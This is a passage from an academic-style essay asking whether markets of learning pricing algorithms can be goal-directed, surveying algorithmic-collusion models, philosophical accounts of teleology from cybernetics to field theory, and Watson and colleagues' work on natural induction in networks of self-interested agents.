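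When sellers cannot see their rivals' prices and their price tests tend to go up and down together, prices settle above the Nash level if demand meets certain conditions. Prices settle at the Nash level if the tests are independent or if every seller can see all its rivals' prices. Light and Wang also construct a market in which small sellers watch one large seller, and positively correlated tests push prices below the Nash level. The same learning rule can therefore help or hurt sellers, depending on which prices each of them can see.

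Correlation can also arise by itself. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) assumes that similar firms face linear demand and first try random prices independently of one another. Each firm then repeatedly fits a line to its own sales and charges the best price according to that line.

In the market above, suppose both firms experiment around $3. Their experiments are unrelated, so at first neither estimate is biased, and each firm moves to its best reply to $3, which is $3.25. Both firms' records now contain a period of low prices followed by a period of higher ones, so the two prices look correlated. This makes demand appear less sensitive to price than it is, and each firm sets its price a little above its best reply. Baek and colleagues prove that once every firm's price is above its own past average, none can be the first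 to drop back below that average. The correlation and the bias therefore persist.

When firms begin below the competitive price, the price approaches the monopoly level of $5, provided their initial experiments are small enough and they then continue for long enough. When they experiment around $4, which is above the competitive price, they end at about $4. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market seeks the monopoly price, since the firms that started around $4 were closer to it.

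The theorem covers only firms whose starting prices are fairly similar and on the same side of the Nash price. With two firms, these conditions hold for at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages. Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, each with its own pricing program, under a more realistic model of demand. For a wide range of starting prices, simulated rents rose above the actual rents, often within a few rounds. The simulation can't show whether Boston's landlords compete, because it assumed that the actual rents were competitive. It does suggest that the mechanism can work outside a very simple model.

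Wu and Zeevi reach a less alarming conclusion about sellers who ignore their rivals. If the sellers never stop making independent random changes to their prices, each gathers enough evidence about the effect of changing its price alone, and prices return to the Nash level. The proof requires the experiments to be strong relative to the bias, but in simulations prices converged even when this condition failed by a factor of 10 or more. If experimentation fades, prices can settle at many different levels, depending partly on chance.

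Sellers also have reasons to avoid this trap. Wu and Zeevi show that a seller whose prices vary much more than its rivals' learns nearly the right response to them, while the others generally do not, so every seller has a reason to experiment more. Sellers who include their rivals' prices in their estimates do better still, because they can experiment less over time. Wu and Zeevi therefore call the high prices "failures to learn".

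The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because random experiments end after the first phase in Baek and colleagues' model, whereas Wu and Zeevi's main result for sellers who ignore rivals assumes that the experiments continue. Someone who thinks there are only equilibria can use this contrast. Every seller pursues its own profit in both models, and changing how long it experiments is enough to create or remove the high-price regime, so there is no need to suppose that the market gained or lost a goal.

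### Spontaneous coupling

Learners can also reach high payoffs without estimating demand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyse Q-learners that do not remember past moves. Each learner keeps just one estimate for each of its two actions, so it can't learn a rule such as "punish the other player for defecting".

The two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does, yet in simulations the programs invest much of the time when g is high.

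Suppose both programs are investing, and each makes a random choice 10 percent of the time, half of which are to keep the money. Keeping it usually earns $3.80, so the estimate for keeping slowly rises above the estimate for investing, and one of the programs switches. The other now earns only $1.80 by investing, so its estimate for investing falls and it soon switches too.

Both programs now earn $2 a round, and their estimates for keeping the money drop quickly because they keep it in almost every round. They seldom invest, so their estimates for investing hardly change and still largely reflect the time when both invested. Soon the estimate for investing is again the higher one in both programs, and they return to investing almost together. Neither has invested alone often enough to correct its estimate.

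Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two programs' errors spontaneous coupling. An observer might take the brief spells of mutual defection for punishment, but the programs have no memory with which to punish. In a continuous approximation in which both start with the same estimates, the cooperative state can exist only if the share of random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

When g is 1.8, this threshold is about 67 percent, far above the 10 percent or less that researchers typically use. When the starting estimates differ, the system behaves chaotically, though it seems to fluctuate around a similar state.

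The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is for a program to work out after each round what the other action would have earned and update both estimates equally fast. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such a program finds the better action in any game where one action is always best. In a pricing example, two firms can each charge $0.50 or $2, and each does better at the lower price whatever the other charges. Programs that update only the estimate for the price they charged can get stuck at $2, while those that update both estimates end at $0.50.

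### Learners that never notice the rival

Simpler programs called bandits treat each price like a slot machine with an unknown payout. They use no information about rivals, including whether any exist. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) found that two bandits playing a Prisoner's Dilemma never collude in the long run if both keep choosing at random some of the time. If the randomness fades, they sometimes collude, and if both follow the same kind of deterministic rule, they always do.

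The upper confidence bound is a deterministic rule that picks the action with the highest sum of estimated payoff and a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often. Baek and colleagues describe an earlier result for two firms that both use this rule in a market without random variation in demand. The programs' internal estimates coincide after two rounds, and from the third round on they always choose the same price. Because neither undercuts the other, neither learns that undercutting is profitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen and colleagues found that prices are consistent with the Nash equilibrium when random demand obscures the results of price experiments, but can reach the joint monopoly level when the results are clear.

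Douglas and colleagues' first finding seems to conflict with spontaneous coupling, which appears among programs that never stop exploring. A likely reason is that a standard bandit averages all the payoffs an action has earned, so its estimates change less and less, while a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate keeps overwriting old results. Still, in both models, high payoffs depend on details of the learning rule that are unrelated to anyone's aims.

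### High prices without a mistake

So far every mechanism has relied on some false estimate. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices need neither a threat nor a failure by someone to optimise, though economists have often assumed they need one or the other. One firm first commits to a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. A second firm then chooses its own pricing policy for profit. If that policy earns the second firm at least as much as random pricing would, both firms earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue.

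The second firm need not react to anything. Suppose that customers will pay at most $1, that they all buy from the cheaper firm, and that production costs nothing. The second firm draws its price at random, so that the chance of its exceeding any price p between $0.37 and $1 is 0.37/p. If the first firm charges p, it earns p × 0.37/p, or $0.37 per customer on average, whichever price in that range it picks. A slight change in the odds can therefore make prices near $1 the first firm's best choice. The second firm then undercuts it most of the time and also earns about $0.37 per customer. Customers pay $0.74 on average, although competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

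A fixed lottery over prices cannot contain a threat, because nothing the first firm does affects it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that some such pairs form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. The high prices are then stable because neither firm would gain by switching to a different algorithm. Other high-price regimes may involve learned punishments, but that interpretation is open to challenge even for Q-learners with memory, the best-known case. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) found that the high prices held up under their tests but the punishment explanation did not.

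### Learning that does not settle

Learners can cycle without ever settling, as some Q-learners do, so the claim that a regime is an equilibrium needs evidence. For example, an established brand may do best when it advertises on a different day from its imitator, while the imitator does best on the same day. If the brand chooses Monday, the imitator moves to Monday, the brand moves to Tuesday, and the imitator follows. Each move improves the mover's own position, but the two cycle for ever. No Lyapunov function can describe such a cycle, because its value would have to be lower each time the pair returned to the same state.

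*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no comprehensive theory of which algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in which games. Researchers therefore have to establish stability case by case, by proof or simulation.

A regime can also last a long time without being an equilibrium. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose pricing programs are certain to end at the competitive price. The owners choose only how fast their programs learn, and they care about all the profit earned along the way. In one example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 9 and the other loses 3.

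An owner can do better with a program slower than the fastest available, even though the low price always pays more. Moving to the low price gains a firm only 1 while its rival charges the high price and 2 once the rival charges the low one, so a program that drops its price quickly also makes the rival drop its price faster. If the rival's learning rate is 1, the owner's best choice is about 0.91.

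Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in a range of markets of this type, both owners choose moderate learning speeds in equilibrium and prices stay high for a prolonged period. In markets where an owner gains more by undercutting a rival whose price is high, each owner always prefers to learn faster. A regulator who watched a market of the first kind for a few months might easily mistake a gradual slide in prices for a stable regime. The view that there are only equilibria should allow for this case, although the owners' separate interests still fully explain it.

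### Explaining the whole without a goal

High prices arise among programs as different as Q-learners that fill in tables, sellers that fit straight lines and bandits that have no information about their rivals. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, obtained them with a much more modern method, in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices. In his simulations, this method could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning in the same kind of market. If the details of a program explained its regime, we might expect such different programs to produce very different regimes. An explanation that follows every cell of one program's table leaves out whatever these cases have in common.

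Economists readily explain a factory's layoffs by citing a recession, without listing the customers who stopped buying. This general explanation can even be better, because the layoffs would probably have happened even if different customers had stopped buying. Similarly, a fact about the market as a whole might explain its high prices better than any account of its individual programs.

This is a good objection to the idea that only the smallest details explain anything, but it does not show that the system has a goal. A recession explains layoffs, although nobody thinks the economy has a goal of cutting jobs. The formula 10/(3 − r) is also a market-level explanation, because it predicts the price from how closely the two firms' prices move together, whether the cause is a nightly reset or a shared trend. A looser version of this explanation covers the coupled Q-learners and the synchronised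 bandits, since none of them learns enough about what happens when it acts alone.

The resemblance between these regimes also has limits. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports simulations in which Q-learning and upper-confidence-bound programs produced high prices only when both sellers used the same algorithm. The regimes also need different remedies. Showing Q-learners what their other action would have earned removes spontaneous coupling, but it would not help against the fixed lottery of prices, because the no-regret firm already uses that information. Someone who grouped the two markets together as "seeking high prices" would therefore choose the wrong remedy for one of them.

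A goal would belong in the explanation if including it led to correct predictions that were not obvious from the separate learning rules. This might be true of a market that reached the same high price from many starting points and returned to it after many kinds of disturbance. Defenders of the view could still trace each recovery to the programs' own rules, but some philosophers hold that having a goal is just behaving in this way, whatever produces the behaviour.

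## The view that reliable recovery is enough for goal-directedness

The idea that having a goal is just a way of behaving owes much to military engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Their work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short paper written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers it central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified objects by what they do rather than what they are made of, so that the same terms could apply to a cat and a torpedo.

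### Purpose as the correction of error

In their scheme, behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A soldier can aim a gun or fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun works. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose of its own.

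Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the gap between the object and its goal controls what the object does next. Such control can overcorrect and cause growing oscillations. They noticed this pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

Under the 1943 definition, a Q-learning program has a modest purpose. It moves each estimate part of the way towards the latest evidence, so the gap between estimate and evidence controls the correction. But under the same definition, a market can recover without having a purpose, as with the two imaginary sellers who settle at $2. The feedback between them is positive, and neither seller opposes a disturbance, which dies out because the loop gain is below one.

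### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961, 1977) put more weight on what a system achieves. As Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel argued that not every goal requires an intention, since a tadpole developing into a frog has none. He looked instead for persistence, which is returning to the path towards an end after being pushed off it, and plasticity, which is reaching that end from many starting points or by different routes.

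Nagel's main example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. These adjustments don't require any part of the animal to represent the 90 percent level.

Neither Sommerhoff nor Nagel applied this account to pricing programs, but a settled market could qualify. The two imaginary sellers show plasticity because they reach $2 from any starting price, and persistence because they return to $2 after an outsider forces one of them to charge $3. By the same standard, a market of learning programs would have a high price as its goal if it climbed to that price from many starting points and climbed back after an experimenter forced a price cut.

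This is a thin sense of "goal". It does not imply that the market, or any program in it, wants high prices or knows that it is helping to produce them. But it does imply that the market will also undo disturbances that nobody has tried yet. A price that had lasted for years only because nothing had disturbed it might not recover if something did. The firms in Baek and colleagues' model would fail the plasticity condition, because the price they end at depends on where they begin.

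### Guidance from a larger structure

Persistence and plasticity describe what a goal-directed system does but not how it does it. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock call their general explanation field theory. In their view, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, a field, that guides it wherever it is. For example, the sound of a ship's engines spreads through the water, so a torpedo can detect it from many positions and after many deflections.

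Dung beetles are a less obvious example. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Researchers found that beetles steer by the Milky Way, and that they became disoriented when small shields blocked their view of the sky. The beetle's brain and legs are essential, but Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, stress that these parts contain no information about which way is straight ahead; the beetle gets that from the sky.

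A field can also consist of many small things. Caribou migrate partly to escape mosquitoes, which in the Alaskan Arctic weigh about 96 million pounds in total at their summer peak and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one animal. The herd moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes, so it is directed by the whole population rather than by any single mosquito.

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, include markets and advertising among the fields that guide people's behaviour. Their account could easily be extended to pricing programs, although they do not do this. A program with hundreds of competitors resembles a caribou among mosquitoes, since no single rival matters much but the general level of prices affects the program whatever it charges. The comparison is weaker for two sellers, because each responds to one rival of its own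 size. McShea and Babcock contrast guidance by a field with this kind of interaction, such as one billiard ball hitting another.

A more serious difficulty is that a field always lies outside the thing it guides, so market prices can guide a single seller but not the whole market. For the whole market to have a goal, something larger would have to steer all the sellers together. Customer demand might do this, since customers who stop buying at very high prices affect every seller at once. But demand alone does not determine where prices settle, as the case of sellers who leave out their rivals showed.

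### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there after a push. It is therefore plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that this problem defeats every attempt to define goals by behaviour and structure alone. Nagel himself accepted that, without some further condition, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and the term would become useless. Treating reliable recovery as enough would also misdescribe faulty systems, since a thermostat stuck at 30 degrees would have 30 degrees as its goal.

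Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification seems to exclude the marble, because the marble supplies no energy of its own. This criterion doesn't determine whether a market of pricing programs has a goal, because the programs run on electricity either way.

Nagel's solution was to require that the variables that disturb a system and those that correct it be able to vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because, by the laws of physics, its distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back. His contrasting example was the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread apart as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. The engine's speed and the arms' angle are linked only because somebody connected them, so if an engineer disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any angle.

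Bedau tried several versions of this condition and found a counterexample to each. If the system must have at least two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because its length changes with the temperature. If it must have two independent correcting forces, a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet qualifies, because both gravity and magnetism bring it back. Requiring the correcting forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, because each responds separately to the water in the blood. The contrast with the governor fails too, because smashing the bowl breaks the link between push and return, much as unhitching the governor does.

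Markets satisfy Nagel's condition too easily. No law of nature ties one shop's price to another's, and if the programs can't see each other's prices, any price at one shop is compatible with any price at the other. The two imaginary sellers therefore meet the condition, as does almost any other pair of pricing programs that returns to a price. The condition may distinguish markets from marbles, but it can't distinguish a market where the programs act to maintain a high price from one where the price merely settles.

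Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. If a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ helped an animal keep its balance, the object's return to the bottom would serve a purpose, even though it would move exactly as the marble does. In a pricing market, the obvious beneficiaries are the sellers' owners. But they would also benefit from a lucky surge in demand, so a benefit to them is not enough to show that the market is directed at producing it.

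### Degrees of goal-directedness

McShea and Babcock regard the marble as goal-directed, but only minimally. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock, 2023) begins its argument for this with the history of physics. A falling rock seemed to Aristotle to be seeking its proper place, but it stopped seeming so once Newton had explained gravity. Nagel had made a similar point in 1961, in a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012). He thought it was an open question whether the line between systems with and without goals has an objective basis, since people have redrawn it as their knowledge of physics improved.

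Babcock then imagines that scientists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes search for food. The microbes would seem less mysterious, but they would still find food from many starting points and after many deflections, so he sees no reason to conclude that they had never had a goal. This is a good reply to one argument for the view that there are only equilibria, which is that a market has no goal if its prices can be calculated from its programs' rules.

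If goals come in degrees, we need a scale, and the theory is less clear about that. Babcock's rule of thumb is that a thing is more goal-directed the more it can stray from its path and still return. A falling rock can hardly stray, a marble can stray a little, and a torpedo much more. McShea and Babcock also count the levels of structure nested inside the thing and the structures running side by side. A beetle, unlike a marble, has separate systems for steering, finding mates and controlling its body chemistry. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, similarly make the degree of a thing's agency depend on the number and depth of the fields inside it.

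These measures could rank two markets in opposite orders. The imaginary sellers with one fixed rule return to $2 from any price but have almost no internal structure. A pair of Q-learners has far more, but might fail to recover from a large price cut. Anyone who calls either market "more goal-directed" would therefore have to specify the measure.

Accepting that goal-directedness comes in degrees also removes part of the disagreement. Those who see only equilibria can agree that a settled market has a goal if a marble has one, because saying that a marble has a goal adds nothing to an account of the forces acting on it. They would still deny that any market is much more goal-directed than a marble, and experiments can help resolve that disagreement.

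### Which goal?

A system's goal may be uncertain even if it recovers reliably. Okasha argues that the same behaviour is usually compatible with many different goals, and that a system can be directed at something it never reaches, like a salmon swimming to a home stream that has dried up. He concludes that goal-directedness is a real feature of nature only if the systems that have it share some internal mechanism. Otherwise, people may be projecting goals onto processes that remind them of human action. He thinks the best candidate for this mechanism is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. A Q-learner's table contains estimates of its own future profit but no target for the market's price, so a market of Q-learners would probably not meet this standard.

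Experiments can at least rule out some candidates. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton rise and sink over a day. An experimenter can use artificial lights to establish that the plankton are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant. The behaviour probably evolved because it provides something else that varies with light, such as safety from predators.

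The same method works on the two imaginary sellers. Suppose each unit comes to cost $1 to make, and both sellers still choose their most profitable replies. The price settles at $3, so the market was not holding it at $2. The market might have been holding each seller's profit at $4, because each still sells 2 units and makes $2 on each. But if costs stay at zero and customers want two more units from each seller at any given prices, the price settles at $4 and each seller sells 4 units. Each seller's profit rises to $16, so the market was not holding profit at $4 either.

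The price and the profit both change, and all that stays the same is that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Calling "the Nash price, whatever it currently is" the market's goal wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the sellers' separate aims. A market with a more substantial goal would hold something steady through changes like these, even when each seller's best reply to the other's current price would move it.

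### Three stricter accounts

Some theorists look for a history of selection, like the one that gave the bird of paradise's dance its function. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mistakes in action* that this "selected effects" theory is meant to answer why a trait is there. It is mainly a theory of functions, and Okasha warns against equating functions with goals, since a stag's antlers have a function but no goal. In a market, this theory would require that the programs' responses exist today because similar responses kept prices high in the past. An owner who discarded programs that started price wars and kept those that avoided them would supply such a history. If the owner chose a program only because it was cheap to run, high prices would be a by-product. Whether selection by survival would be enough is as open to dispute here as it is for Gaia.

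Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich require the parts of a goal-directed system to maintain the whole that maintains them, as the heart pumps the blood that keeps it alive. With this organisational approach, they try to explain the purposes of living things in natural terms. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* compares the approach with Kant's treatment of purpose in nature. McShea and Babcock use hurricanes to show how it differs from their own field theory. A hurricane produces an eye and a surrounding wall of cloud that help to sustain it, which is enough for field theory, but it does not regenerate the conditions it depends on as an organism does. Pricing programs also seem to fall short of the organisational requirement. High prices bring in money that pays for the programs, and the programs help to keep prices high, but they do not build or repair one another. Their owners might also keep running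 them if prices were competitive.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether it is useful to treat a system as though it had beliefs and desires. Okasha reports that Dennett sees no sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Desmond and Huneman give a related test for organisms, under which talk of agency is dispensable if we could explain just as much without it. For a market, one could compare the forecast "prices will return to $5" with rival forecasts, such as that prices will stay wherever the last disturbance left them. The rivals need to be about as simple as the original forecast, because a full simulation of every program should predict at least as well as any summary. *Carving teleology at its joints* (2024) takes a formal approach, distinguishing kinds of goal-directedness by the "temporal depth" of a system's model of the world, roughly how far through time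 the model extends. A Q-learner that gives weight to future profit might have some temporal depth, but that would not automatically give the market any.

### Tests for a market

Watching a system is often not enough to tell these possibilities apart. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey and appear to plan them, but experiments described by Okasha showed that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines in view. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson took rats that had learned to press a lever for food and made the food unattractive to them. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops is sensitive to whether the food is still worth having.

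Researchers can intervene in a market in similar ways. None of the following tests would be decisive alone, and defenders of the different accounts would weigh them differently.

- Recovery from many disturbances. Prices should return after cuts and increases of various sizes, whichever seller makes them, and from many starting points.
- Recovery beyond what an untrained system shows. If programs with random policies bring prices back equally well, learning does not explain the recovery.
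- Responses fitted to the threat. Hill and colleagues point out that blood has to clot when there is an injury and not at other times. Likewise, programs that defend a high price should respond differently to a rival that undercuts them and to a fall in everyone's costs.
- New means when the usual ones are blocked. If an experimenter prevents one seller from responding to a price cut, the others should find another way to restore the price. A marble fails this test, because it stops at any barrier across its path.
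- An effect on the whole that explains why the mechanism exists. There should be evidence that the programs learned their responses, or that owners kept them, because those responses held up the market's price.

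## The view that a network of self-interested parts can learn

The programs in a market may each learn separately. Richard Watson of the University of Southampton and his colleagues argue that a network connecting such parts can also learn, even though no part intends this and nobody designed the network to do it. They call this process natural induction. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it in *Natural Induction* with simulated masses joined by springs, which do not reproduce and have no goals.

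Their claim also bears on the dispute about Gaia. Dawkins objected that the Earth had no rivals from which natural selection could have chosen it. His objection matters only if selection alone can fit the parts of a system together, which is the standard view in biology. Futuyma (2017), in *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis*, calls natural selection "the only known cause of increase in fitness". Buckley and colleagues could accept that statement, because they define adaptation by problem-solving rather than fitness. They count a system as adapted if it gets better at solving a problem with experience, and finds better solutions than it would by always taking the next step that brings an improvement. By this definition, a biosphere could become adapted without reproducing.

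### Settling, giving way and shaking

Each spring in the simulation has a natural length, at which it neither pushes nor pulls. When many springs join the same masses, they can't all be at their natural lengths at once. The masses come to rest in a compromise that leaves some springs stretched and others squeezed. The energy stored in the springs is

V = the sum, over all springs, of ½ × k × (r − l)²

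Here r is the distance between the two masses that a spring joins, l is its natural length and k is its stiffness. A spring with a stiffness of 10 and a natural length of 10, held at a length of 12, stores ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 units of energy. The masses move in directions that reduce V, and stop when no small movement would reduce it further.

Real springs also give way a little. If something holds a spring at 12 for long enough, its natural length creeps upwards:

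rate of change of l = (k / γ) × (r − l)

The constant γ measures how strongly the spring resists lasting deformation. It is large, so the creep is slow. By the time the natural length has reached 11, the stored energy has dropped from 20 to 5. The masses and the springs both reduce the same quantity, but the springs do so much more slowly.

These two steps alone produce a memory. In a trial with 15 masses, Buckley and colleagues let the springs give way while the masses rested in one arbitrary arrangement, and the masses then returned to it from more than 98 percent of starting positions. By the standard of persistence and plasticity, the system had acquired a goal, although the arrangement was special only because the masses had happened to stop there.

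Improvement requires a third step, which is to shake the system repeatedly. Each shock scatters the masses but leaves the springs' natural lengths unchanged. The masses then settle into another arrangement, where the springs again give way slightly before the next shock. Over many rounds, the springs adjust to what these arrangements have in common. Low-energy arrangements tend to have larger basins of attraction, so the masses settle into them more often and the springs adjust to them more.

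### Selfish changes and Hebb's rule

The same cycle can occur among agents that pursue their own interests, as Watson, Mills and Buckley, in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (2011), had already shown. Each agent i in their model chooses between two options, written s = 1 and s = −1, and receives the payoff

u_i = the sum, over all other agents j, of ω_ij × s_i × s_j

The number ω_ij is the strength of the tie between agents i and j. A positive tie rewards them for choosing the same option, and a negative tie rewards them for choosing different ones. Each agent picks the option with the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. It also changes its ties, much more slowly, in whichever direction increases its payoff at that moment.

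If two agents have chosen the same option, s_i × s_j is 1, and each gains from a higher ω_ij. If they have chosen differently, the product is −1, and each gains from a lower one. With r as the size of each small step, the selfish change is therefore

change in ω_ij = r × s_i × s_j

This is Hebb's rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 for connections in the brain, and which people often summarise as "neurons that fire together wire together". A Hopfield network, a simple neural network with the same equations, uses the rule to store patterns that it can later restore from damaged copies, an ability called associative memory. Agents that care only about their immediate payoffs thus change their ties exactly as a Hopfield network changes its connections when it learns.

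Such a network can also settle into patterns it was not trained on, which combine pieces shared by several stored patterns. Designers of memories usually consider these new patterns a nuisance. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) credits Watson and colleagues with the insight that they help in a search for good solutions, because a new combination of pieces may be better than any arrangement the network has visited.

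### Four firms and two file formats

Suppose four firms each use one of two file formats, X or Y. Firms A and B do a lot of business together, as do C and D, and each of these two ties has a strength of 1. The four ties across the pairs each have a strength of 0.4. For each tie, a firm gains the tie's strength if the other firm uses the same format and loses that amount if it doesn't.

If all four firms use the same format, each earns 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. If A and B use X while C and D use Y, each earns 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both situations are equilibria, because even in the divided market, a firm that switched formats by itself would earn −0.2.

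If a disturbance gives every firm a random format, and the firm with the most to gain switches first, the market usually reaches a common format. Of the 16 possible starting points, 14 lead there, and the other two are the divided market, which stays divided. For instance, if only D uses Y, D has more to gain by switching than C does, so D joins the others before C can join D.

Each time the market settles, every firm adds 0.01 to its ties with firms that use its format and subtracts 0.01 from the rest. The ties within the pairs grow every round. The ties across the pairs grow in an average of seven rounds out of eight and shrink in the other, for a mean gain of 0.0075 a round. After 40 rounds, the ties within pairs are at 1.4 and those across pairs at about 0.7. A firm in the divided market then has one tie of 1.4 holding it to its old format and two ties of 0.7 pulling it to the other.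 Soon afterwards the two ties together exceed the one, and all 16 starting points lead to a common format.

The firms are better off even if we measure their payoffs by the original ties. By that measure, the first firm to leave a divided market goes from 0.2 to −0.2, which is why it never left before the ties were altered. With the altered ties, it leaves, its partner follows, and all four end up with 1.8.

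The ties must change slowly. If they moved by 0.5 a round and the first round happened to produce a divided market, the ties across the pairs would drop to −0.1, and 14 of the 16 starting points would then lead to division. *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks* (Watson, Mills and colleagues) compares this kind of failure to overfitting, in which a neural network learns the peculiarities of a few early examples. The order of moves also matters, because if the four firms switched in random order, both outcomes would be equally likely and slow changes to the ties would on average favour neither.

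### Results in larger networks

The 2011 simulations used random order and much larger networks. In one, 100 agents formed 20 groups of five, with ties of strength 1 inside each group and 0.01 between groups. Each group could settle on either option whatever the others did, so there were more than a million equilibria. Only the two in which all agents chose the same option had the highest total payoff.

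The network reached one of those two after 0.08 percent of shakes with the original ties, and after 95.8 percent following 150 rounds of selfish changes to the ties. Even 0.08 percent is several hundred times the rate expected if every equilibrium were equally likely, which fits the premise that better equilibria have larger basins.

The network also took an average of 76 rounds to find a best equilibrium for the first time, compared with 1,010 when the ties stayed fixed. Memory alone can't explain this, because the network had not yet visited the equilibrium it was becoming more likely to find. Watson and colleagues attribute it to generalisation. Any two groups agree slightly more often than they disagree, so the ties between them strengthen. Together, these ties make agreement among all 20 groups more likely before it has ever occurred.

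The second network was harder because no solution could satisfy every agent. It had 120 agents with about eight ties each, half of them positive and half negative. If A must match B, B must match C, and C must differ from A, the three conditions cannot all be met, and a large random network contains many such conflicts. After 500 rounds, the most common outcome had a higher total payoff than 99.56 percent of the outcomes before the ties changed. Watson and colleagues calculated all these payoffs from the original ties, so the improvement could not have come merely from a change in how outcomes were scored.

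Buckley and colleagues found similar improvements with 300 masses. In eight of 10 runs, the final arrangement's energy, measured with the original springs, was more than three standard deviations better than the average without deformation. If such results follow a bell curve, fewer than one unaided attempt in 700 would do as well. In another test, they used rigid springs to represent a problem outside the learning system and added weaker, deformable springs around them. Again, eight of 10 runs beat the average by more than three standard deviations.

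They then used the rigid springs to represent MaxCut, a standard computer science problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. In eight of ten runs, the system with learning beat the average for the same system without learning by more than four standard deviations. These are large effects, but ten runs is a small sample, and the system wasn't compared with the best methods for solving MaxCut.

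Later work covers more kinds of problems and networks. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks* (2023) applies the method to satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) reports the effect in a model of neurons more realistic than the usual Hopfield network.

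*Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) argues that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems meet the basic conditions for natural induction, and that natural selection may sometimes preserve adaptations that natural induction produced. This gives biologists a reason to look for the process in nature, but meeting the conditions is weaker evidence than an observed case.

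### Whether markets meet the conditions

None of these papers tests natural induction in a market or among AI agents. Watson and colleagues mention a business that changes its trading partners to earn more from its current pricing plan, but only as an illustration. Whether learning algorithms could take part in natural induction depends on how well their markets match the model.

The first difficulty is identifying the ties. Among pricing programs, the obvious candidate is the effect of one seller's price on another's profit. That effect depends mostly on how readily customers switch between sellers, which a pricing program can't change. Programs that choose suppliers or trading partners fit the model better, because they can do more business with partners that suit them. A Q-learner's table is another possible candidate, since it changes slowly and determines how the program responds to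 a rival. But its entries change in response to the program's profits, and showing that these changes are equivalent to Hebb's rule would take a separate argument.

There must also be several equilibria. The two imaginary sellers have only one, at $2, so reinforcing it would achieve nothing. Watson and colleagues make the same point about a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Markets in which programs can settle at many different prices are more promising cases.

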